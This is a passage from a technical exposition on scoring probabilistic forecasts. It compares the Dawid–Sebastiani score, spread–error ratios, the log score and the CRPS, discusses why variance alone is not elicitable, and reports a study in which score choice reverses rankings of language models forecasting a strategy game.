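Lindgren compared the Dawid–Sebastiani score with the squared error in a simulation where, as a variable x increases, the outcome's mean falls and its variance grows steeply. Lindgren fitted three models to 20 observations and tested them on 2,000 new ones, some of them outside the original range of x. In one model both the mean and the variance could change with x, and in another only the mean could. The second model's average squared error was 7.39, only about 6 percent worse than the first model's 6.99. The gap was much wider on the Dawid–Sebastiani score, where the second model scored 4.82, the first 1.51 and the true model 1.08. Even a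 proper score can mislead on the data used for fitting. On the 20 original observations, the first model scored 0.94, better than the true model's 1.00, because it had adapted to the noise in those observations.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score is proper but not strictly proper. For the exponential wait, one forecaster might issue the true distribution and another a bell curve with the same mean and variance, both equal to 1. The bell curve gives a 16 percent chance to a wait of less than zero, which is impossible, but the two forecasters get the same score for every possible outcome. Their expected log scores differ, at 1.00 for the exponential forecast and 1.42 for the bell curve.

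*Generalized Bayesian Likelihood-Free Inference* (2021) notes that the score becomes strictly proper if forecasters must choose from a family in which the mean and variance determine the distribution. The normal distributions are one such family, and for them the score ranks forecasts exactly as the log score does. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) extends the score to several quantities at once by replacing the variance with a covariance matrix. This version works for any distribution with a finite mean and covariance.

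A score that uses only the forecast's mean and variance can still give an infinite penalty. If all 50 runs of a weather model are dry, the predicted variance of rainfall is zero, and any rain makes the score infinite.

### Average spread against average error

Weather forecasters often ask a simpler question, which is whether the forecasts were as uncertain as they were wrong. They usually work with an ensemble, a set of M model runs that together represent the predictive distribution. The spread is the square root of the average variance among the runs, and the error is the square root of the average squared error of the ensemble's mean. The spread–error ratio is

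√((M + 1)/M) × spread/error.

*GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning model for weather ensembles, uses this formula, as does *STIPP* (2026) for forecasts over the French Alps. The factor in front corrects for the size of the ensemble. The average of M random draws from the true distribution differs from the true mean by an error with variance v/M, so even a perfect ensemble has an expected squared error of v(1 + 1/M). With 10 runs, the root-mean-square error is about 5 percent larger than the spread, and the factor brings the ratio back to 1.

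The target for the ratio is 1, and any forecaster can hit it by reporting a variance equal to their own average squared error, however bad their means are. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) therefore reads too much into the ratio when it takes a value close to 1 as the sign of a "well-calibrated" ensemble. In the running example, suppose a forecaster reads the signal backward and reports a mean of −0.8X instead of 0.8X. Their average squared error is 2.92, so reporting a variance of 2.92 gives a ratio of exactly 1. The Dawid–Sebastiani score does penalize the mistake, with an average of 2.07 for this forecaster, 1.00 for the base-rate forecast and −0.02 for the best forecast. Forecasts drawn too far toward the average can also reach a ratio of 1 in this way.

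The ratio also doesn't measure whether the forecaster assigned the variances to the right days. Suppose the true variance is 1 on half the days and 9 on the other half, and a forecaster with perfect means swaps the two. The average predicted variance and the average squared error are both still 5, so the ratio is 1. The average Dawid–Sebastiani score rises from 2.10 for the correct variances to 5.65 for the swapped ones. A forecaster who predicted a variance of 5 every day would score 2.61.

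A ratio that differs from 1 is also hard to interpret. *GenCast* warns that bias can be mistaken for a problem with the spread. If the forecaster in the running example reports the correct variance of 0.36 but a mean that is always 0.5 too high, the average squared error is 0.61 and the ratio is 0.77. A ratio below 1 is usually taken to mean that the spread is too small, but here it is caused entirely by the error in the mean.

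### The squared gap, and a false report that wins

Averaging over all the cases is what lets swapped variances through. An evaluator might therefore compare the variance with the squared error in each case separately, and penalize the squared gap between them:

((y − μ)² − σ²)².

The reasoning seems sound. A squared error is lowest on average when the report equals the mean of its target. The target here is (y − μ)², whose mean is the true variance if μ is right. To keep the forecaster honest about μ, the evaluator can add the squared error of the mean, for a total penalty of

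(y − μ)² + ((y − μ)² − σ²)².

For the exponential wait, truthfully reporting a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 gives an expected penalty of 9, while reporting a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 1.64 lowers it to 5.8.

To see why, let Z = y − m be the outcome's deviation from the true mean and d = μ − m the error in the reported mean. For any given d, the best variance to report is the average of (Z − d)², which is v + d². What remains of the squared gap is then the variance of (Z − d)² itself. Since (Z − d)² = Z² − 2dZ + d², that variance is

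(E Z⁴ − v²) − 4d E Z³ + 4d²v.

The middle term contains E Z³, the third central moment, which measures skewness. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long right tail. If it is zero, the truthful report, d = 0, gives the lowest penalty. If it is positive, a small positive d lowers the penalty, because the middle term falls in proportion to d while the last term grows only with d².

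For the exponential wait, v = 1, E Z³ = 2 and E Z⁴ = 9. The squared gap contributes 8 − 8d + 4d² and the squared error of the mean contributes 1 + d², which add up to

9 − 8d + 5d².

This is 9 at d = 0 and reaches its minimum of 5.8 at d = 0.8. The best report is therefore a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 1 + 0.64 = 1.64.

The false report gains on long waits. After a wait of half an hour, the truthful forecaster's penalty is 0.81 and the false one's is 1.69. After a wait of four hours, which has a probability density of less than 0.02, the truthful forecaster's penalty is 73 and the false one's is about 15. Squaring an already squared error makes the rare long waits dominate the average, so a forecaster lowers the average penalty by moving the reported mean toward them.

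The size of the distortion depends on the units, because the formula adds a squared quantity to a fourth power. For any distribution, the error in the mean that gives the best score is d = 2 E Z³/(1 + 4v). If the evaluator measures the wait in hours, the best mean to report is 1 hour 48 minutes. In minutes it is almost 2 hours, and in days it is 25 seconds more than the true mean of 1 hour.

One remedy is to ask for the skewness as well. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) gives the expected value of the error-spread score, which subtracts a correction from the gap before squaring it:

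((y − μ)² − σ² − γσ(y − μ))².

Here γ is the forecast's skewness, the third central moment divided by σ³. For the exponential wait, the truthful report has an expected penalty of 4, the lowest possible. But a symmetric forecast with mean 2 and variance 2 also has an expected penalty of 4, so the correction removes the reward for reporting a false mean but does not penalize it.

### Why the variance needs the mean

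The failure of the squared gap is an example of a general result. Gneiting calls a property of a distribution elicitable if some score makes its true value the only best report. The mean is elicitable but the variance is not, so no score that takes only a variance and an outcome can reliably make the true variance the only best report.

The cold front example proves that no score for a reported variance alone can always make the true variance the best report. Suppose the day's high has a mean of 66 degrees if the front arrives in the morning and 74 if it arrives in the evening, with a variance of 0.25 either way. If such a score existed, a forecaster who knew when the front would arrive would do best to report 0.25 in either case. Now take a forecaster who considers the two cases equally likely. The expected penalty of any report is the average of its expected penalties in the two cases,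 and 0.25 has the lowest in both, so it is still the best report. But the variance of the high is now 16.25, because the forecaster doesn't know which mean applies.

Brehmer shows that if two distributions have the same variance, mixing them with weights λ and 1 − λ increases the variance by λ(1 − λ) times the squared difference of their means. But if two distributions share the value of an elicitable property, every mixture of them must share it too. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, trace this condition to Kent Osband's 1985 thesis.

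The proof needs two distributions with different means, so it doesn't apply if everyone knows the mean. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes the standard case in finance, where analysts assume that the expected return is zero. The variance is then the average squared return, which is elicitable like any other average. The usual score, QLIKE, is the Dawid–Sebastiani score with μ set to zero, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. The assumption causes little error for daily returns. With a true mean of 0.05 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percent, the best variance to report is 1.0025 instead of the true value of 1. For the exponential wait, the best report would be 2, twice the true variance.

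When the mean is uncertain, the evaluator has to ask for both the mean and the variance. Fissler and Ziegel prove that the two are elicitable as a pair. Squared errors can elicit the average of y, which is the mean, and the average of y². The variance is then the average of y² minus the squared mean. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) therefore classes the variance as 2-elicitable, meaning that an evaluator can compute it from two reported numbers that are elicitable together. Brehmer notes that skewness is also elicitable when reported with the lower moments.

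This gives a repair for the score that failed. The evaluator compares σ² + μ² with the raw square y²:

(y − μ)² + (y² − (σ² + μ²))².

In the faulty version, the target (y − μ)² contained the forecaster's own μ, so the forecaster could change the target by changing μ. The new target, y², doesn't depend on the forecast. The first term is lowest when μ is the true mean, and the second is lowest when σ² + μ² equals the true average of y², so reporting the true mean and variance minimizes both terms.

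The table gives the expected value of each measure for the truthful and the false report of the exponential wait:

| Measure | Mean 1, variance 1 (true) | Mean 1.8, variance 1.64 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the mean | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Squared error divided by variance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared error plus variance | 2.00 | 3.28 |
| Spread–error ratio (target 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared gap | 8.00 | 4.16 |
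| Squared error plus squared gap | 9.00 | 5.80 |
| Repaired version | 21.00 | 29.93 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | 1.00 | 1.49 |

A practical drawback of the repaired version is that it depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the true mean of the high is 70 degrees and the variance is 16. Doubling the reported variance adds 256 to the expected penalty, but raising the reported mean by one degree adds nearly 20,000, because 71² exceeds 70² by 141. If a forecaster's reported mean is fixed at 71, the best variance to report is zero, and if it is fixed at 69, the best is 155. The score works properly for forecasters who know the true mean, but a slight error in the mean gives them an incentive to report an absurd variance. Measuring temperatures from a reference fixed in advance, such as the seasonal average, greatly reduces the problem.

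The Dawid–Sebastiani score avoids this problem because it uses only the difference y − μ and the variance. A change of units adds the same constant to every forecaster's score. *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions* (2022) gives the general formula for a family that includes both this score and the repaired one. Each member comes from a convex function of the mean and the average square. The sum of their squares gives the repaired score, and minus the logarithm of the variance gives the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is the better choice for most purposes.

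### Several outcomes for one forecast

The proof that the variance is not elicitable assumes a single outcome per forecast. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, show that two are enough to escape it. If y₁ and y₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, half their squared difference is equal to the variance on average. The penalty

(σ² − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)²

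is therefore lowest on average at the true variance, and the forecast's mean plays no part. For the exponential wait, reporting a variance of 1 has an expected penalty of 5 and reporting 1.64 has 5.41.

Independence is essential here but easy to lose. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) considers a regulator that asks a drug company what share of patients a drug helps. The company is uncertain about that share, and the regulator can test the drug on only a few patients. With one patient, the regulator can elicit the mean of the company's belief. With two, it can also elicit the variance, but no finite number of patients is enough to elicit the median or the mode.

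For example, one company may be sure that the drug helps 60 percent of patients, while another thinks the share is equally likely to be 30 or 90 percent. Both give a single patient a 60 percent chance of improving, but their forecasts differ for two patients. The first company gives a 36 percent chance that both improve, and the second gives 45 percent.

The second company treats the two patients' results as dependent, because both depend on the same unknown share. For this company, half the squared difference between the results is 0.15 on average, although each result has a variance of 0.24. The remaining 0.09 is the variance of the unknown share. Similarly, half the squared difference between the readings of two thermometers in one city shows how much the thermometers disagree, but almost nothing about how uncertain tomorrow's weather is.

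A survey can provide a thousand nearly independent answers to compare with one forecast. The evaluator can then calculate the sample mean ȳ and the sample variance s², and use the penalty

(μ − ȳ)² + (σ² − s²)².

The sample variance s² must divide by n − 1. Dividing by n would give, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the true variance, which is half when there are two outcomes. For 1,000 draws from the exponential distribution, the truthful report has an expected penalty of about 0.009, all from sampling error, compared with about 1.06 for the false report of mean 1.8 and variance 1.64. The false report loses its advantage because s² measures deviations from the sample's mean, not the forecaster's.

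The extra outcomes don't help if the evaluator applies the faulty formula to each one and averages the penalties. The false report still gets the lower penalty, 5.8 against 9, however large the sample. If the evaluator instead averages the squared errors first and then compares that average with σ², the error in the reported mean that gives the lowest penalty is 4/(n + 4), which is 0.8 with one outcome, 0.29 with ten and 0.004 with a thousand.

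With that many outcomes, there is little reason to compare only the mean and variance. On a yes-or-no question, the mean determines the whole distribution, including the variance, which is p(1 − p) for a share p. On a question with five possible answers, scored from 1 to 5, different distributions can have the same mean and variance. In one population, half the people answer 2 and half answer 4. In another, three quarters answer 3 and the rest split evenly between 1 and 5. Both have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, so a simulator that predicted one when the truth was the other would match both perfectly. Yet the two populations have no answer in common, which comparing the shares directly would show.

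## How the log score weighs errors in mean, spread and shape

When the true distribution and the forecast are both normal, only errors in the mean and variance can worsen the log score, and a short formula gives how much each one worsens it. When the true distribution is not normal, forecasts that do equally well on every moment-based measure can have very different log scores.

### The penalty for a wrong mean or spread

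Suppose outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and the forecast is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The log score for an outcome y is

ln σ + ½ ln 2π + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The squared error averages s² + (m − μ)², so the expected log score is

ln σ + ½ ln 2π + (s² + (m − μ)²)/(2σ²).

The true distribution would get ln s + ½ ln 2π + ½ as a forecast of its own outcomes. Subtracting this leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra penalty for the forecast's errors:

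ln(σ/s) + (s² + (m − μ)²)/(2σ²) − ½.

The log score is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. An extra penalty of 0.1 nats means the forecast gave the outcomes about 10 percent less density, in the geometric mean, than the true distribution did.

Suppose tomorrow's high has a true mean of 70 degrees and a true standard deviation of 4. A forecaster who predicts the right mean but halves the standard deviation to 2 scores 0.81 nats worse on average than one who gets both right. Doubling it to 8 makes the score only 0.32 nats worse. The log of the predicted standard deviation changes by 0.69 in either direction, so the difference comes from the squared errors. They average 16, which is four times the variance that the overconfident forecaster predicted and a quarter of what the cautious one predicted. The difference grows with larger mistakes. Predicting a standard deviation of 0.4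 makes the average score 47 nats worse, while predicting 40 makes it 1.8 nats worse.

For small errors, the penalty is close to ½a² + b² nats, where a is the error in the mean, in true standard deviations, and b is the relative error in the standard deviation. A mean that is off by 0.1 standard deviations adds 0.005 nats. A standard deviation that is off by 10 percent adds about 0.01 nats (0.009 if it is too large, 0.012 if it is too small). In the temperature example, an error of 0.4 degrees in the standard deviation is therefore penalized about twice as much as the same error in the mean.

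Errors in the mean and spread also interact, because the formula divides the squared error in the mean by the reported variance. Suppose the true standard deviation is 4 degrees and the forecast is always 3 degrees too warm. The penalty is 1.93 nats if the reported standard deviation is 2 and 0.28 if it is 4. It is lowest, at 0.22, if the reported standard deviation is 5, which also minimizes the Dawid–Sebastiani score. Widening the forecast in this way reduces the penalty from ½a² to ½ ln(1 + a²), where a is the error in the mean divided by the true standard deviation. If the mean is three standard deviations off, the penalty falls from 4.5 nats to 1.15.

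Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that the Dawid–Sebastiani score penalizes overstating the spread by some factor less than understating it by the same factor, whatever the shape of the distribution. The log score has the same asymmetry for normal, exponential and several other families, but for the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, it penalizes the two errors equally.

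This affects forecasters who are unsure of the spread. Suppose the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 2 or 8 degrees. The variance then averages (4 + 64)/2 = 34, so the best normal forecast has a standard deviation of 5.8 degrees, which is above the geometric mean of 4. Buchweitz and colleagues describe such a shift toward a larger spread as hedging, which proper scores are supposed to discourage. In this example, however, the forecaster is reporting honestly, because 5.8 degrees is the standard deviation of the outcome when uncertainty about the spread is included.

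### When the log score agrees with squared error

If two forecasters issue normal distributions with the same constant variance σ², their average log scores differ only because of their squared errors. The difference is

(MSE_A − MSE_B)/(2σ²),

where MSE is each forecaster's mean squared error. Jewson uses this to show that the likelihood and the squared error rank such forecasts identically. *Halo*, a method for forecasting time series, starts from the same fact. *Halo* (2026) notes that training a model to minimize squared error amounts to fitting normal distributions with a constant variance. Minimizing absolute error amounts to fitting Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails.

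In the running example, the best forecast has a mean squared error of 0.36 and the base-rate forecast has 1.00. If both forecasters reported a variance of 1, their log scores would differ by 0.32, but they differ by 0.511 because the better forecaster also correctly reports a smaller variance.

Squared error and the log score can rank two forecasters differently when the variance changes from case to case, even if both report it correctly, because the log score penalizes an error in the mean more when the variance is small. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 degree on calm days and 5 degrees on stormy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Forecaster A's mean is 1 degree off on calm days and exactly right on stormy days. Forecaster B's is exactly right on calm days and 2 degrees off on stormy days. These errors add 0.5 to A's average squared error and 2 to B's, but they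 add 0.25 nats to A's average log score and 0.04 to B's, so A does better on squared error and B does better on the log score.

### When a reported NLL is a moment measure

The formula for the expected log score assumes a normal forecast, but it uses only the mean and variance of the true distribution. It therefore holds for outcomes of any shape, with s² as their variance. The log score of a normal forecast equals half its Dawid–Sebastiani score plus ½ ln 2π (about 0.92).

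Many machine learning papers report an "NLL" computed from this formula. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026), for example, defines the negative log-likelihood by assuming a normal predictive distribution and inserting the predicted mean and variance. If the model's predictions are normal distributions, the result is its log score. Even then, the result cannot show whether the normal shape was right, because any other true distribution with the same mean and variance would give the same average score.

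Replacing a forecast with a fitted normal distribution loses information when the original forecast was not normal. Many statistical models produce thousands of simulated outcomes instead of a formula for the density, and an analyst may fit a normal distribution to these values and calculate its log score. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) point out in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* that this ranks models exactly as the Dawid–Sebastiani score does, and they warn that the resulting score is not strictly proper. A model that correctly simulated two separate peaks would get no credit for them, because the score uses only the mean and variance of the simulated values. Readers of a reported NLL therefore need to know which density it was calculated from.

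### Smaller errors or better-stated uncertainty

A low log score can come from accurate means, well-chosen variances or both. In *Quantification vs. Reduction*, Kelen, Jung and Benczúr (2025) object that researchers often treat a better NLL as proof that a model quantifies its uncertainty better, when the model may just have less uncertainty.

Suppose model A has a mean squared error of 1 and always predicts a variance of 1, which matches its actual errors. Model B has a mean squared error of 0.25 but always predicts a variance of 0.1, which is far too small. B's log score of 1.02 is better than A's 1.42, even though B's predicted variance is much less accurate.

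Kelen and colleagues add that the usual theory of proper scores assumes a fixed true distribution. If the outcome is an exact function of the inputs, the only uncertainty is the model's own error, so improving the model changes the distribution it is supposed to report. The log score alone therefore cannot support a claim about the quality of the variances. It is still a valid measure of the whole forecast, since B's forecasts did give more density to the outcomes.

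Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, split the expected log score into the entropy of the true distribution and the forecast's divergence from it. Since the true distribution is unknown, they estimate the divergence from the disagreement between several trained models. For instance, two models with a variance of 1 and means of 0 and 1 have an estimated divergence of 0.25. The estimate would be zero if both models made the same mistake. It also depends on the stated variances. When Fishkov and colleagues raised all the variances without changing the means, most of their divergence estimates fell.

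That split separates noise from model error, whereas Kelen and colleagues want to separate the size of the errors from the accuracy of the stated variances. For normal forecasts this takes only the outcomes. Let c be the average of (y − μ)²/σ² over many cases, which should be 1. Multiplying every variance by c would lower the average log score by

½(c − 1 − ln c).

This is the penalty for misjudging the overall size of the errors. It is zero for model A, where c is 1, and 0.29 for model B, where c is 2.5. With properly scaled variances, B would score 0.73, which is 0.69 better than A, entirely because its errors are smaller. If the variances differ from case to case, the rest of the score also depends on whether the model assigned larger variances to the cases with larger errors.

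Even a full split of the score reveals little about uncertainty in the variance itself, which Kelen and colleagues find has almost no effect on scores. Suppose the variance in each case is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. For someone who doesn't know which value applies, the correct forecast is an equal mixture of the two normal distributions, but it beats a single normal distribution with variance 1 by only 0.009 nats on average. A forecaster who knew the variance in each case would beat that single distribution by 0.072 nats.

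### Training a model on the log score

The log score is also a common objective for training neural networks that predict a mean and a variance. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) found that this can produce poor means. They trained a network to reproduce a sine wave with amplitude 0.4 and noise of standard deviation 0.01. After ten million updates, the network trained on the log score still had not fitted the whole curve, while training on squared error fitted it in a hundred thousand.

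During training, the mean is adjusted according to the slope of the log score with respect to μ, which is (μ − y)/σ², so a large predicted variance makes the adjustment small. Where the network fits badly, it learns to predict a large variance, and this slows any further improvement of the mean. If the predicted variance matches the squared error, the slope has a magnitude of 2.5 at a point with an error of 0.4 and 100 at a point with an error of 0.01. The network therefore keeps refining the parts it already fits well, while its predictions elsewhere stay close to a base-rate forecast, with a crude mean and a variance large enough to cover the errors.

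However, the failure is clear when the log score is used for evaluation. Over whole cycles of the wave, a flat forecast with a matching variance scores 0.16 and the correct forecast scores −3.19, where lower is better. The true curve is still the best answer under the log score, but training takes far too long to reach it.

Seitzer and colleagues proposed β-NLL, which multiplies each case's log score by σ^(2β) and treats this factor as a constant during each update. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training on the log score, and setting it to 1 trains the mean as squared error would. They found that 0.5 usually gave the best compromise. They advised against using β-NLL to evaluate models, because its value does not reflect model quality.

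Later papers use β-NLL as a standard baseline. *CAAL* (2026) proposes a method for choosing which atmospheric data to label and compares it with β-NLL and with an alternative called Faithful, in which only the squared error trains the mean. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) argues that most of the proposed remedies need extra tuning and often make the predicted means worse.

Neither remedy prevents overconfidence. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested β-NLL and a variant of Faithful on a problem where ordinary training produced variances that were too small. β-NLL improved the log score on new data by about 0.9 nats, less than a tenth of the improvement from the paper's own method. Both losses still fit the variance to the mean's errors on its own training data, which are smaller than its errors on new data.

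### Two peaks with the same mean and variance

Suppose the true distribution consists of two equally likely normal peaks, centered on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. One forecaster issues this distribution, and another issues a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

Every measure that uses only the forecast's mean and variance gives the two-peaked forecast and the single bell curve identical results, for every outcome. Their expected log scores are 1.42 nats for the two-peaked forecast and 2.14 nats for the bell curve. The difference of 0.72 nats means that the bell curve gives the outcomes, on geometric average, less than half the density that the two-peaked forecast does. Its density is highest at 0, where outcomes almost never fall, and at 2 its density is 0.12, compared with 0.40 for the true distribution.

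The opposite mistake, predicting two peaks when the truth is the single bell curve, produces a larger loss, 2.10 nats, because many outcomes fall in the gap between the predicted peaks. A forecaster who only suspects that there are two peaks therefore does better to mix the two shapes than to choose one.

Skewness has a similar but usually smaller effect. A normal forecast with the right mean and variance loses 0.42 nats on the exponential wait, which has a skewness of 2. The loss falls to 0.089 nats for the total of four such waits, which has a skewness of 1, and to 0.021 nats for the total of sixteen, which has a skewness of 0.5. Halving the skewness cuts the loss to roughly a quarter, so a normal forecast is often good enough for totals and averages of many independent quantities.

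When a forecast misses the skew in a distribution, the average loss can understate how wrong it is about rare events. A wait has a 1.8 percent chance of exceeding four hours, but the bell curve puts that chance at 0.13 percent. Someone using the forecast to plan for long waits would underestimate their frequency by a factor of more than ten.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution with the same variance. A standard example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. About 1 outcome in 300 from this distribution falls more than five standard deviations from the mean. Under the normal distribution, fewer than 1 in a million do.

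If outcomes follow this heavy-tailed distribution, a normal forecast with the correct mean and variance scores 0.19 nats worse on average than the correct forecast. About 0.12 of this comes from outcomes more than three standard deviations from the mean, which make up only 1.4 percent of cases. A single outcome five standard deviations out scores 13.4 under the normal forecast and 7.0 under the correct one. That difference of 6.4 nats is as much as the normal forecast loses over 33 cases on average, so a short record can easily contain too few extreme outcomes to reveal the problem.

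If the true distribution is normal and the forecast is heavy-tailed, the loss is only 0.10. When forecasters are unsure about the tails, the log score therefore favors tails that are somewhat too heavy. If the true tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite, every normal forecast has an infinite expected log score.

### The CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, also uses the whole forecast but is less sensitive to extreme outcomes. Let F(z) be the forecast's probability that the outcome is at most z. Once the outcome y is known, the ideal value of F(z) would be 0 for every z below y and 1 for every z from y upward. The CRPS adds up the squared gaps between the two:

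CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z, the squared gap is the Brier score for the question of whether the outcome will be at most z. The CRPS is thus a total of Brier scores over all thresholds. It is also equal to

E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures how far the forecast's draws are from the outcome, and the second allows for how far they are from one another.

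James Matheson and Robert Winkler introduced the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) in 1976. It is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean, and it has the same units as the outcome. A normal temperature forecast with a mean of 70 degrees and a standard deviation of 4 has a CRPS of 0.93 degrees if the high is 70 and 4.87 degrees if it is 77. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error. Weather services like the CRPS partly because they can calculate it from a set of model runs without estimating a density.

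The table gives the extra log score and extra CRPS for several mistakes. The CRPS is in units of the true standard deviation.

| Truth | Mistake in the forecast | Extra log score | Extra CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Mean off by 0.1 standard deviations | 0.0050 | 0.0028 |
| Normal | Standard deviation 10% too large | 0.0085 | 0.0013 |
| Normal | Mean off by 1 standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.27 |
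| Normal | Standard deviation halved | 0.81 | 0.046 |
| Normal | Standard deviation doubled | 0.32 | 0.092 |
| Two peaks | Single normal, same mean and variance | 0.72 | 0.043 |
| Exponential | Normal, same mean and variance | 0.42 | 0.026 |
| Heavy-tailed | Normal, same mean and variance | 0.19 | 0.012 |

For small errors, the log score penalizes an error in the standard deviation twice as much as an equally large error in the mean, while the CRPS penalizes the standard deviation error half as much as the mean error. Missing the two peaks carries a larger penalty than a mean error of one standard deviation under the log score, but only about a sixth of that error's penalty under the CRPS. Both scores penalize every error in the table, so the CRPS will eventually rank the correct forecast first, but a forecaster with the right means can do well on it even if the forecasts have the wrong shape.

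The scores also differ in how they penalize overconfidence. The CRPS penalizes doubling the standard deviation exactly twice as much as halving it, whereas the log score penalizes halving it more. Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states. Among ten leading forecasters, the four with the widest distributions ranked an average of 2 places higher under the log score than under the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS.

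Because the CRPS has the outcome's units, cases with large uncertainty dominate its average. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, give an example with two normal outcomes whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. Halving the forecast's standard deviation worsens the expected log score by 0.81 nats for either outcome, but it worsens the expected CRPS ten times as much for the more uncertain one. A forecaster who predicts that outcome well can therefore get the better average CRPS despite predicting the other outcome much worse. Bolin and Wallin propose a rescaled CRPS that avoids this, but they note that the weighting is sometimes desirable, as with counts of disease cases, where it gives more weight to counties with more people.

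### Rare and extreme outcomes

When an outcome falls far outside a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of the distance, while the CRPS grows in proportion to it. Between five and ten standard deviations from the mean, the log score rises from 13.4 to 50.9 and the CRPS from 4.4 to 9.4 standard deviations. A faulty thermometer reading therefore raises an average CRPS less than an average log score, but the CRPS also gives a smaller penalty for missing a real extreme that the forecaster should have considered possible.

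*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that the CRPS gives the same expected score to forecasts whose errors differ only in sign. Suppose a flood has a 1 percent chance of causing 100 million dollars of damage and a 99 percent chance of causing none. One forecaster puts the chance of damage at 2 percent and another at zero. Both are off by one percentage point, so they have the same expected CRPS. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the 2 percent forecast is only 0.003 nats higher than for the true probability, while the expected penalty for the forecast of zero is infinite.

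Even in the heavy-tailed example, most of the normal forecast's extra CRPS comes from the middle of the distribution, because a heavy-tailed distribution is more concentrated near its center than a normal distribution with the same variance. Thresholds more than two standard deviations from the mean contribute less than 1 percent of the extra CRPS.

Evaluators sometimes try to correct for this by counting only high thresholds or weighting them more heavily. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, prove that no such weighting guarantees a correct tail. For any true distribution, they can construct a forecast with a different kind of tail whose expected weighted CRPS is as close to the best value as they like. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) extends the result to every proper scoring rule, including the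 log score.

The log score is no exception. Suppose a forecast replaces 0.1 percent of the true distribution with a very heavy-tailed one. Far enough out, it gives extreme values many times their true probability. Yet its expected log score is at most about 0.001 nats worse, for the same reason that mixing in a small share of the base-rate forecast worsens the score so little. The log score is thus a strong test for tails that are too light and a weak one for tails that are too heavy. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) suggests that combining several scores might get around the problem, but says there is no gain in using proper scores merely to decide whether a tail is right or wrong.

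### Opposite rankings of language models

The choice of score can reverse a conclusion about which forecasters are better. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 28 language models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, on a benchmark made from the strategy game Freeciv. Each model read a report on a simulated world, then forecast quantities such as a nation's treasury or population and gave probabilities for events such as the treasury exceeding its earlier level. For each quantity, the models gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. Merrill and colleagues turned these percentiles into distributions and scored them with the CRPS. They scored the event probabilities with the Brier score.

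Models with greater general capability, as measured by an index of other benchmarks, did better on events, with a rank correlation of 0.45, but worse on quantities at the longest horizon, with a correlation of −0.42. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second correlation runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so the strength of that relationship is very uncertain.

The reversal might have arisen because the questions about events differed from those about quantities. To test this, Merrill and colleagues calculated both scores from the same percentile forecasts, for the four kinds of quantity that often decline in the game. For the Brier score, they asked whether each outcome would exceed the median outcome for its question and turn. The correlations were 0.50 for the Brier score and −0.51 for the CRPS. Because the forecasts were identical, only the choice of score could explain the difference.

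The more capable models extended growth trends further upward. Their 90th percentiles were much higher than those of weaker models, while their 10th percentiles were about as well calibrated. When growth stopped, the high percentiles were far above the outcome. The correlation between capability and CRPS performance was −0.62 in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention, and 0.61 in series that grew linearly before a similar drop. The negative correlation also appeared in data on US measles from 1928 to 1962, which Merrill and colleagues had not selected for unusual outbreaks, but not in data on influenza.

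For measles, more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the outcomes. Their CRPS could still be worse, because it adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, including those far above any outcome that occurred.

For example, suppose an outbreak has a 90 percent chance of ending at 100 cases and a 10 percent chance of ending at 1,000. A cautious forecaster always predicts exactly 100 cases. A bold forecaster gives 100 cases a 90 percent chance and 10,000 cases a 10 percent chance. At every threshold between 100 and 1,000, the bold forecaster has the correct probability and the better expected Brier score, 0.09 against 0.10. Between 1,000 and 10,000, the cautious forecaster scores 0 and the bold one 0.01. Because this small gap extends over 9,000 cases, the expected CRPS is 90 for the cautious forecaster and 171 for the bold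 one.

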